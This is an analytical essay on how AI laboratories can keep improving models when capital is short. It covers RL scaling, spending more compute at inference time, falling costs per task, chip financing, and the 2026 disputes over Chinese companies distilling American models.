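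Even if RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, that can be very valuable. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82%. A customer would see a new capability, regardless of the results of the 64-try test on individual steps.

RL can do a lot to improve maths, but R1's RL stages produced no lasting gain in factual recall. *DeepSeek-V4* compares three base models before any post-training. V4-Pro, which has more than five times V4-Flash's total parameters, scored far higher on a test of short factual questions, with 55.2 against 30.1 for V4-Flash and 28.3 for V3.2. It was only a little better on a set of maths problems, with 64.5 against 57.4 and 60.5 respectively. A laboratory that keeps an old base could make up part of the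 gap in factual recall by letting the model search for facts, though each question would take more work.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size for an RL run grows predictably with the available compute. If this holds for pretrained language models, a laboratory that keeps increasing its RL compute will eventually need a larger base model.

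### How long RL could carry a laboratory

Take a laboratory that has spent a tenth as much on RL as on pretraining its current base. It can't pay for a new pretraining run, but each year it can afford RL worth half of one. If the gains follow the simple law, with the same improvement for each tenfold increase, and the laboratory keeps training the same model, the arithmetic is easy:

| Year | Total RL compute, relative to pretraining | Tenfold steps gained that year |
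|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | – |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.16 |

The second year brings a third of the first year's gain, and the third year brings a fifth of the first year's gain. A laboratory whose RL already matched its pretraining would gain only 0.18 of a step in the first year. The example leaves out better methods and new kinds of tasks, which would increase the gains, and ceilings, which would reduce them.

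So a laboratory with a good base model that has had little RL could probably keep improving it for a year or two, mainly on maths, programming and computer work that a program can check. DeepSeek's sixteen months with the V3 design fit that guess, though it was also improving its data and methods. By its own estimate, V4-Pro was still three to six months behind the best models at release. The leading laboratories have probably used up more of the cheap gains already, and would get most of their further gains from tasks they have neglected so far.

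A laboratory would see the gains from RL running out in its own measurements first. Doubling RL compute would no longer raise success on held-out problems, or would raise it only when the model wrote longer answers. Scores might also keep rising on the training tasks but not on separate tests, as happened in some of Khatri's runs with small batches. Outsiders would have less evidence, but they could watch whether successive updates of the same model bring smaller gains at the same cost per task, and whether a rival's new base model overtakes it with much less RL.

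## Spending more compute on each answer

Much of the improvement from RL appears only when the model writes longer solutions, so part of the cost comes after training, each time somebody uses the model. A laboratory can also use more compute on each answer without further training.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts, more agents

The simplest method is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. Many commercial models have a setting for this, usually called thinking effort. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an agent working from an ordinary bug report fixed one program 47% of the time at low effort and 99% of the time at high effort. A clearer task description helped just as much, though, raising the success rate to 99.6%. On three of the other four tasks, the agent nearly always succeeded at any setting, so longer reasoning made little difference.

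A system can also make many attempts at a question and let a checker choose among them. The checker might be a program that runs software tests, or a second model trained to score answers or individual steps. Alternatively, the model can revise one answer repeatedly. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that repeated revision worked best on easy questions, while hard ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Their model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones while revising, so they added a step that picks the best version from the whole sequence.

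Several agents can also share a task, for instance with one dividing up the work and the others doing the parts. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), which compares agents that work with data, this raised the cost per task 1.7-fold for the models that already investigated most thoroughly and fourfold for those that tended to answer too early. The choice of model affected cost much more. At list prices in October 2026, a run with the ordinary agent cost $8.46 on GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents on Z.ai's GLM.

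### When repeated attempts help

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, as in the 64-try test of base models.

With p = 0.1, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one right answer, and 22 attempts give about 90%. Harder questions quickly get expensive:

| Chance on one attempt | Chance after 10 attempts | Attempts needed for 90% |
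|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 10% | 65% | 22 |
| 1% | 10% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,302 |

The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is right, but the system still has to find that attempt. If it picks at random, its success rate stays at 10% however many attempts it makes. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also one in ten of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts about ten right answers and nine wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 53% of the time. More attempts don't raise that percentage, but a checker that accepted only one in a hundred wrong answers would raise it to 92%.

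*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) describes this pattern in AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system. Success kept rising with the number of attempts when any correct program counted, but levelled off when the system had to choose ten programs to submit. More attempts can also produce more wrong answers that the checker scores highly. Snell and colleagues first trained a checker on solutions written by GPT-4 and found that picking the highest-scoring of several answers was enough to exploit the checker's mistakes, probably because their own model's solutions differed from GPT-4's.

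The attempts also aren't really independent, since one model makes them all and may repeat the same error. If a model has a 20% chance of answering half of the questions correctly and no chance on the rest, its average on a single attempt is 10%, as before, but after 22 attempts it has solved about 50% of the questions instead of 90%. Villalobos and Atkinson report that Minerva, a Google model for maths, stopped improving after a certain number of attempts even when one correct answer was enough, as one would expect if it had no chance of solving some problems.

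### Trading training for inference

Villalobos and Atkinson asked how much training compute a laboratory could save by spending more on each answer while keeping performance the same. Their estimates, made when GPT-4 was the best-known model, depend heavily on the kind of task:

| Task | Increase in compute per answer | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts | 10–100× | About 10× |
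| Step-by-step reasoning, or work that splits into easier parts | 100–1,000× | About 100× |
| Work with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000–1,000,000× | 1,000–10,000× |

These trades are better than they look because training takes far more compute than a single answer. Training GPT-3 took about as much compute as producing a trillion tokens with it, so using a hundred times more compute on one answer is trivial beside a new training run. The last row is the least certain because Villalobos and Atkinson had seen that trade only in programming and formal proofs, and they had to extend their curve over twice the range of the data.

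Snell and colleagues tested the trade directly on 500 competition maths problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and another model about 14 times larger. They gave both options the same total compute, counting training and use together. A model M times larger costs M times as much to train and M times as much per token. If the laboratory keeps the small model and spends the difference on inference, it can multiply the compute behind each answer by

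**M + 3 × (M − 1) ÷ R**

where R is the number of tokens the model will produce in use divided by the number it saw in training. The 3 is there because a token costs about three times as much compute in training as in use.

With M = 14, a model that produces few tokens (R = 0.16) can use about 258 times as much compute per answer. The multiple falls to 63 at R = 0.79 and to only 16 at R = 22. A heavily used model can therefore use little more compute per answer than the larger model would have used.

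Extra inference beat the larger model on easy and medium questions, and more generally when the model had few answers to produce. On the hardest questions it helped very little, and the larger model usually did better. Matching the method to the difficulty of the question also needed up to four times less compute than taking the best of many attempts. The comparison favored extra inference because the larger model gave only one quick answer to each question. The totals also left out the compute that Snell and colleagues used to judge each question's difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per question.

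According to *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters can beat one with 405 billion on a 500-problem maths test if it uses a carefully tuned search method. The best method depended on the model, the checker and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and also found that no method was best in every case. The best achievable result, however, kept rising with the compute budget. Maths problems are a favourable case for this approach because they need little factual knowledge.

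GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a harder test of the trade because it also requires knowledge. In MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70%, while one trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. This agrees with the first row of the table above. The cost ratio is probably below 14, since a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and cheaper per token. Epoch AI says the trade works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude, and that returns diminish outside it.

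### How much of the progress came from spending more

A new model may set a record because it is better or because it used more compute per question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the two using token counts and prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted the trend in scores over time, with and without holding the cost of running the test constant. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast at constant cost. On AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, rising costs explained much less of the progress. They suggest that RL may have improved those scores without directly raising the cost of inference.

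This is only a correlation, since the expensive models were often also better trained. The cost of running frontier models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Longer tasks also explain some of the rise. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates using more compute on the same task from taking on larger tasks, which would also cost more for a person to do. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon, the length at which half their attempts fail, for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. If failures are cheap to spot and a second attempt is as likely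 to work as the first, the average cost per success roughly doubles, to 6%. But if a skilled person has to read every result, checking could cost more than the model does.

### Ten cents a query or a larger training run

Take some invented round numbers. A laboratory can improve its answers by spending $100 million more on a larger training run, or it can get the same improvement from its present model by spending 10 cents more on each query. The two cost the same at

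**$100 million ÷ $0.10 per query = 1 billion queries**

Extra inference is cheaper than the larger training run below a billion queries and more expensive above that. A service with 300 million users who each ask one question a day, an example from Villalobos and Atkinson, would pass a billion queries in under four days. But a specialist tool that handles a million difficult jobs a year would take ten years to spend $100 million on extra inference, even at $10 a job.

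The larger model would also cost more to run. If each of its answers cost 4 cents more than a plain answer from the current model, the cost difference between the two options would shrink to 6 cents per answer, and the break-even point would rise to about 1.7 billion queries.

A laboratory that can't raise $100 million might choose to spend more on inference even above the break-even point. It would pay more in total, but customers would cover the cost as they used the model, provided they were willing to pay the higher price. Inference scaling therefore saves capital when tasks are few and each is worth a lot, such as finding a difficult proof, fixing a costly software fault or doing the laboratory's own research. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to keep the versions that use the most compute for internal use or for a few customers.

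For a mass-market product, inference scaling mostly moves spending from training to serving. A company with that many users has a reason to spend more on training instead, to make each answer cheaper, so popularity can increase the need for up-front money. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes one way to do this, by training a smaller model on more text than usual. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that about 16 times more training compute can cut the compute per answer about fivefold.

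*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference that improves answers for outside users from inference that a laboratory uses in its own training programme. The second kind needs capital up front, as pretraining does, because customers don't pay for it until the resulting model is on sale.

### Whether the cost lasts

The break-even calculation assumes that the extra cost stays at 10 cents, and Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how long such costs last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises Ord's argument. RL mainly helps models make good use of longer outputs, so users have to pay for longer outputs to get the benefit. A laboratory can spread training costs over all its users, but it pays for inference with every use. If returns from RL and pretraining weaken, more of the progress has to come from inference, and the cost burden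 persists.

The Epoch AI essay accepts much of this. For tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, spending on more inference often seems more efficient than spending on more RL, and the first model to manage a new task may be very expensive to use. But the cost of a given level of ability then falls quickly, by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third of o4-mini's. Ord's comparison of costs on METR's tasks included only models that were the best available when they came out, so it couldn't show this fall. Epoch AI also doubts his estimate of the returns to RL, which rests on little data.

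Falling inference costs change the break-even calculation substantially. If the laboratory handles 500 million queries a year at a constant 10 cents each, extra inference costs $50 million a year and the total passes the price of the larger training run after two years. If the cost per query falls tenfold each year, the bills for the first three years are $50 million, $5 million and $0.5 million, and the total never reaches $56 million. If it falls fivefold each year, the total never reaches $63 million. In both cases the larger run would never pay for itself, though it would also get cheaper if the laboratory waited.

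Falling costs help only if the laboratory is content with the quality it has today. Epoch AI describes falling costs for abilities that already exist, while Gundlach and colleagues measured rising costs for the newest models. The burden Ord describes could therefore be temporary for each ability but permanent at the frontier, where laboratories keep taking on tasks that need more compute. This difference probably explains much of the dispute.

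The fall in cost also depends partly on training new models. GPT-5.2 was cheaper than o4-mini for the same score because OpenAI had trained a better model, and distillation, which the essay lists as one cause of the fall, needs a stronger model to copy. Without new models, costs would keep falling for a while as chips and serving software improved, but probably more slowly. According to the essay, there may also be a size below which models can't have strong general abilities, heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and benchmarks may overstate how capable they are.

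### Cheaper tokens and cheaper tasks

Developers charge by the token, but customers care about the cost of a finished task, which is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. If the price per token falls 40% and a newer model uses twice as many tokens, the task costs 20% more. Epoch AI found that the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but the February 2026 essay acknowledges that this is poor evidence about reasoning models because it ignores how many more tokens they generate.

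In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues avoid the problem by pricing whole benchmark runs. The cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best score for their price, and about half as fast across all models. After removing the effects of cheaper chips and stronger competition, they attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better methods. The fall ranged from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest GPQA Diamond scores to 31-fold for the highest.

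Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, covers a later period and finds a slower fall. Zhu placed hundreds of models on one scale of ability and estimated how the posted price per token changed at a constant ability. From January 2025 to July 2026 it fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the ability scale give central estimates between 29% and 59%. The prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year, so nearly all of the gain came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price. That is another reason to think prices would fall more slowly if laboratories trained fewer models.

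Zhu couldn't establish whether the cost of completing a task fell. The only token counts available date from July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. Every estimate is compatible with both a rise and a fall, and Zhu has withdrawn an earlier per-task result. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, whom Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. They track the cheapest way to reach each level across models, reasoning settings and token limits. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest routes, so Zhu can't use them to confirm or refute that figure.

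The thirteenfold and 40% figures can both be right. A customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months, adjusting the settings each time, might see something like the thirteenfold figure. A customer who always buys the newest frontier model and lets it reason for longer could easily end up paying more per task.

### Serving needs chips that somebody has financed

Customers pay to use a chip, but someone has to buy it first. In the billion-query example, if the extra 10 cents per query goes entirely to renting chips at $2 an hour, each query gets three more minutes of chip time. A billion queries then take 50 million chip-hours, or about 5,700 chips running nonstop for a year. At $20,000 each, the low end of the "tens of thousands of dollars" that Epoch AI gives for AI chips, those chips would cost their owner about $114 million up front, before buildings and power.

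The $100 million training run would use just as many chip-hours, but it would need about 23,000 chips at once to finish in three months. Inference scaling lowers that peak and lets a laboratory add chips as customers arrive. The laboratory may never have to raise the money for those chips itself, but a cloud company or its lenders must, and investors have recently been wary of cloud companies. If cloud companies stop building, a laboratory that planned to buy more inference as it grew will find less for sale or pay higher rents.

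If a fixed stock of chips is already fully used, using ten times as much compute per answer means producing a tenth as many answers. Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve, even though Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Better serving software can get more answers from the same chips, but much of the recent growth in capacity came from new ones. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the calculating power of its AI chips grew 2.6-fold, partly because newer chips suit this work better. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Using several agents for each task would use up that capacity several times faster.

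Epoch AI has also warned that compute for serving models will run short if current trends continue, especially for long agent tasks. It expects the price of frontier access to rise for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper models that soon match today's best. A laboratory short of capital could deliberately do something similar by reserving its heaviest inference for the customers who pay most. Its best results could keep improving for a while on the chips it has, but each further improvement would take compute away from more ordinary users.

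## Distillation and the need for a stronger teacher

A smaller model that answered nearly as well would free some of that compute. Laboratories usually make such models by distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher that must already exist. Distillation lets a laboratory serve more people on the same chips, and lets a company with less money learn from a model that somebody else paid to build.

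### What the student learns from

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In ordinary pretraining, the developer compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next in the text:

**ordinary loss = −ln s(w)**

Here s(w) is the probability that the model gave to w, the actual next token, and a lower loss is better. Distillation in its original form replaces the actual token with the teacher's whole set of probabilities:

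**distillation loss = −Σ t(a) × ln s(a)**

where t(a) and s(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token a, and the sum runs over every token the models know.

Suppose the text so far is "She put the kettle on the", and only four words are possible. The teacher gives "stove" 60%, "hob" 25%, "table" 10% and "roof" 5%. If the student gives them 40%, 30%, 10% and 20%, its distillation loss is 1.16. The loss is lowest, at 1.03, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Ordinary training on a text that continues with "stove" would only push the student towards "stove". Distillation also teaches it that "hob" would have been reasonable and "roof" would not.

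A company that uses a rival's model over the internet normally sees only the text the model writes. The company can still train a student on that text with the ordinary loss, but each token is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so the student learns less from it. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert points out that the original method is impossible with such models because they don't provide the necessary information. What people now call distillation is mostly training on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote.

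Text alone can still save a lot of compute, because a teacher can write careful solutions to exactly the problems a developer cares about, and such solutions are rare on the open web. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Ho, estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 into another model, while pretraining even a small model well takes trillions. But the student in that case had already been pretrained, so a company that distills from a rival's text still has to pay for its own base model.

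### What limits the student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, ran a large controlled study of the version that uses full probabilities in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and measured how well each student predicted text outside its training data.

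The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. The researchers' formula starts from that loss and adds a term for how imperfectly the student imitates the teacher. The extra term shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens, so a very capable student ends up about as good as its teacher. Some students in the experiments did better than their teachers, so the teacher's loss isn't a strict limit. Past a certain point, improving the teacher made a small student worse, because the teacher's probabilities became too hard for it to imitate.

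Whether distillation saves compute depends on who counts the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues estimate the total as

**FLOP ≈ 3 × F(student) × student tokens + F(teacher) × student tokens + 3 × F(teacher) × teacher tokens**

where F is the compute a model needs to process one token, roughly two FLOP per parameter. The three parts are training the student, running the teacher to get its probabilities, and training the teacher. Take a student with 1 billion parameters and a teacher with 10 billion, each trained on 200 billion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, running the teacher takes 4 × 10²¹, and training the teacher takes 12 × 10²¹. A developer that already has the teacher pays for the first two parts, or 30% of the total. If it has also stored the teacher's probabilities, it pays for 7%.

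| Situation | Better choice for a student of a given size |
|---|---|
| A teacher exists and the compute budget is modest | Distillation |
| A teacher exists and the compute budget is very large | Ordinary training does at least as well |
| The developer must train a teacher to make one student | Ordinary training |
| The teacher will train many students or also serve customers | Distillation may be better |

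Ordinary training needs a larger compute budget to catch up with distillation when the student is larger. The third row matters most for the question of capital. If a laboratory wants only one model and has no teacher, training a teacher first wastes compute. Distillation saves compute overall when several students share a teacher. Otherwise, the saving goes to a student developer that didn't pay for the teacher.

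These results are about predicting web text. Companies now distill mainly to teach reasoning and computer work, which would otherwise take a long period of RL. A teacher might save a larger share of compute there, but nobody has published a scaling study of this kind of distillation with comparable controls.

### Distilling your own model or someone else's

A leading laboratory that distills its own model has everything it needs, including the teacher's full output probabilities and unedited reasoning. It can also have the student write text and train it on the teacher's probabilities for that text, which corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably distilled from its larger models, and Epoch AI thinks they plausibly have several times fewer parameters. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the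 smaller model does noticeably worse on some benchmarks.

For such a laboratory, distillation mostly cuts the cost of serving customers, but some large models may exist mainly to train other models. Lambert says leading laboratories keep some models internal to generate training data. He also recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes this largely to good distillation from unreleased versions of Opus.

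A company that distills a rival's model avoids most of what that model cost to develop. It also avoids the large upfront payment that a research cluster requires, because it can buy another model's output as needed. Lambert describes buying output this way as a shortcut to more compute for anyone. When he helped build Olmo 3, an open American model, the team generated synthetic data using millions of chip-hours from a government supercomputer and cloud credits, because it could not have bought the equivalent chips.

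### The allegations of 2026

American laboratories forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing so. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 unauthorised accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the requests concerned reasoning, programming and tool use. DeepSeek also asked Claude to grade answers against written criteria, which can supply scores for RL. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

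Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method and that leading laboratories use it on their own models. It objects to unauthorised distillation by competitors, whose progress it says depends "in significant part" on what they extracted.

The American government went further on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and they call DeepSeek's published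 training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. A spokesperson called the accusation baseless and said that distillation is common practice everywhere, including in the United States, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry accused Washington of double standards, since American companies had reported distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. It also called the regional restrictions in American user agreements unfair but didn't address the individual campaigns. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's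 *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

The ministry has a point about American companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, the American laboratory Thinking Machines used other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

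The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in early 2025, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the advisory's date range. The error makes the advisory weak evidence about the original V3 and R1, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek did no distilling.

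### What 16 million exchanges would cost

Neither Anthropic nor the agencies say how many tokens the companies obtained per exchange or what they paid. Assume that each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of output at $25 per million tokens:

**16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens, and 32,000 million-token units × $25 = $800,000**

On these assumptions, MiniMax's share would cost about $650,000, Moonshot's $170,000 and DeepSeek's $7,500. Lambert thinks 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange is more likely, because agents produce long records when they program. That would raise the total to 160–400 billion tokens and the cost to $4–10 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because part of those records would be input, which costs less than output.

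Even $10 million is small next to the R&D compute budgets that Denain and Wu found, the smallest of which was $141 million. The teacher's owner sets prices to cover the cost of running the model and some share of its development, spread over all its customers. A company that buys answers for training pays the same price as one that buys them to fix its software, so it can get something that cost billions to develop for a few million dollars, if the answers transfer the teacher's abilities.

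### How much distillation explains

Neither the company nor the agencies measure how much the distilled data improved any Chinese model. The number of exchanges measures effort, and a developer may have bought data that turned out to be useless.

Lambert is sceptical of the larger claims. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a model of its size, though he thinks the amount MiniMax and Moonshot obtained could meaningfully improve their post-training. By comparison, Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples. But developers often find that a given teacher's outputs make their student worse, and fitting the data into the rest of the training is itself a research problem. He wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' post-training.

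In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important. Developers use a teacher's text mainly at the start of post-training, to introduce a new kind of behaviour, and then do much more work with RL. As the RL stage grows, the early examples account for less of the final performance. He also thinks that Anthropic's Fable 5 appeared too late to have affected Kimi K3. The agencies, by contrast, say that Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train K3, but they give no evidence of what difference it made.

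*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that losing access to American models would not greatly slow the Chinese laboratories. It compares distillation with the American practice of paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could hire experts too, but buying a model's answers is far cheaper and easier. Lambert and the Zyphra researcher know this work first-hand, but they also have some interest in defending it, since Lambert builds open models and Zyphra trains on other models' outputs.

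Epoch AI's Ho gives distillation more weight. He starts from a rough tenfold difference in compute between the leading laboratories and many of their Chinese and open-model competitors, and considers what could offset it. Inventing better methods probably doesn't favour the smaller laboratories, because experiments take compute. Leaders and followers can both copy published ideas. Distillation helps the followers more, and Ho guesses that it narrows the gap severalfold without closing it. He calls the evidence patchy. Part of it comes from Olmo 3, which beat other open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, but its developers also used several other techniques.

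Epoch AI's data give a similar answer. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the Epoch AI index, with an estimated eleventh of the training compute. Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which would be about threefold in that time. Distillation, tuning to public benchmarks and errors in the estimates would have to explain the remaining factor of nearly four. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the true remainder could easily be much smaller or larger.

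A several-fold saving is large for a company that is short of money. But a saving of that size is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development, because these companies also pretrain large models, run their own RL and publish methods that others adopt.

### What doesn't transfer

DeepSeek used R1 to teach a range of smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The scores, as Epoch AI collected them, show what the students lost:

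| Model | Active parameters | AIME, competition maths | MATH, easier maths | GPQA, graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Easy maths transferred best. The student with about a fifth of R1's active parameters scored fewer than five points below R1 on MATH but more than 20 points below it on each of the other two tests, and the smallest student lost more than 13 points even on MATH. The 32-billion-parameter student lost more than nine points on GPQA, although it has nearly as many active parameters as R1. R1 has many more parameters in total but activates only some of them for each token, so it may have more room to store facts. The estimated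 compute saving from distillation therefore depends on the test, ranging from severalfold on GPQA to a hundredfold on MATH.

Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other work. OpenAI's mini models, for instance, tend to struggle with tasks that need a lot of factual recall. RL doesn't fix this weakness either, and neither method seems a good replacement for a larger base model that has learned more.

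### When a student passes its teacher

RL can take a student past its teacher because the student learns from its own attempts, which a program can check without the teacher's solutions. In a small example, the contest-programming rating of DeepSeek's R1 improved far more in its second round of RL than from the 800,000 worked examples that came before.

The teacher's examples reduce the compute needed to start this RL. If a model solves a type of problem once in a thousand tries, it needs about a thousand attempts for each success it can learn from. If examples from a teacher raise the rate to one in twenty, it needs only about twenty attempts, a fiftieth of the compute. As the Zyphra researcher points out, a developer can do without a teacher by sampling many answers, keeping the best, training on them and repeating, though this uses more compute. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any examples.

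A follower can make progress without a stronger teacher, but having one saves compute when the follower enters a field in which its model almost always fails. Lambert's example is a physics benchmark on which the American laboratories are far ahead. A follower could collect problems, buy a leading model's solutions and use them for a first round of training. It would then have to do the same long RL training as everyone else on its own chips, and most of that compute goes into generating attempts that must come from its own model.

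The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" by distilling. That would be true of a company that only imitated other models. Lambert thinks a student model could pass its teacher, citing from memory a case in which Sonnet passed Opus, but he considers this unlikely for Chinese models. To stay ahead, a company would also need enough compute to keep improving its model once there was no stronger one to distill.

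### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models on its index. Many of the leading open-weight models come from the Chinese companies in the advisory. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and counts back to the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. This lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, or 8 points on the index, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Under a stricter test, which requires the open model to score higher outright, the lag was six months. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the lag averaged three months by the looser test.

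The true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Results for particular skills vary:

- On cybersecurity tasks, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, found a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity for the previous version, GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months in earlier tests.
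- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.
- On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months.

One would expect a steady lag of a few months if followers learned everything from the leaders' latest models, but also if they used similar methods with less compute. The lag therefore can't establish how much they depend on distillation. A better test would come if the leaders stopped releasing better models while the followers' compute kept growing.

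### If the teachers stall or close

Leading laboratories have already made their models harder to distil. OpenAI hides its reasoning models' full reasoning by default, Google stopped showing Gemini's, and Anthropic now has its models summarise their reasoning, which makes the output less useful for training. Lambert says that a teacher's data would be very hard to train on without the full reasoning. But followers no longer depend on the American models for it, because open-weight reasoning models provide it. Lambert also reports that developers often get better results from a smaller, unexpected teacher than from the strongest one available.

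Closing access would cost the leaders money, because selling access to developers is a large part of their business. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will give that up. Ho suggests that a laboratory could reserve its best model for itself or selected customers, so that followers would learn from a model one step behind. The blog Interconnected, which is separate from Lambert's newsletter, expects a permanent end to distillation to be a "temporary setback" for some Chinese laboratories. Independent companies would suffer most, because large technology companies have data from their own products, while independent companies would have to pay people for data out of the same budget as chips.

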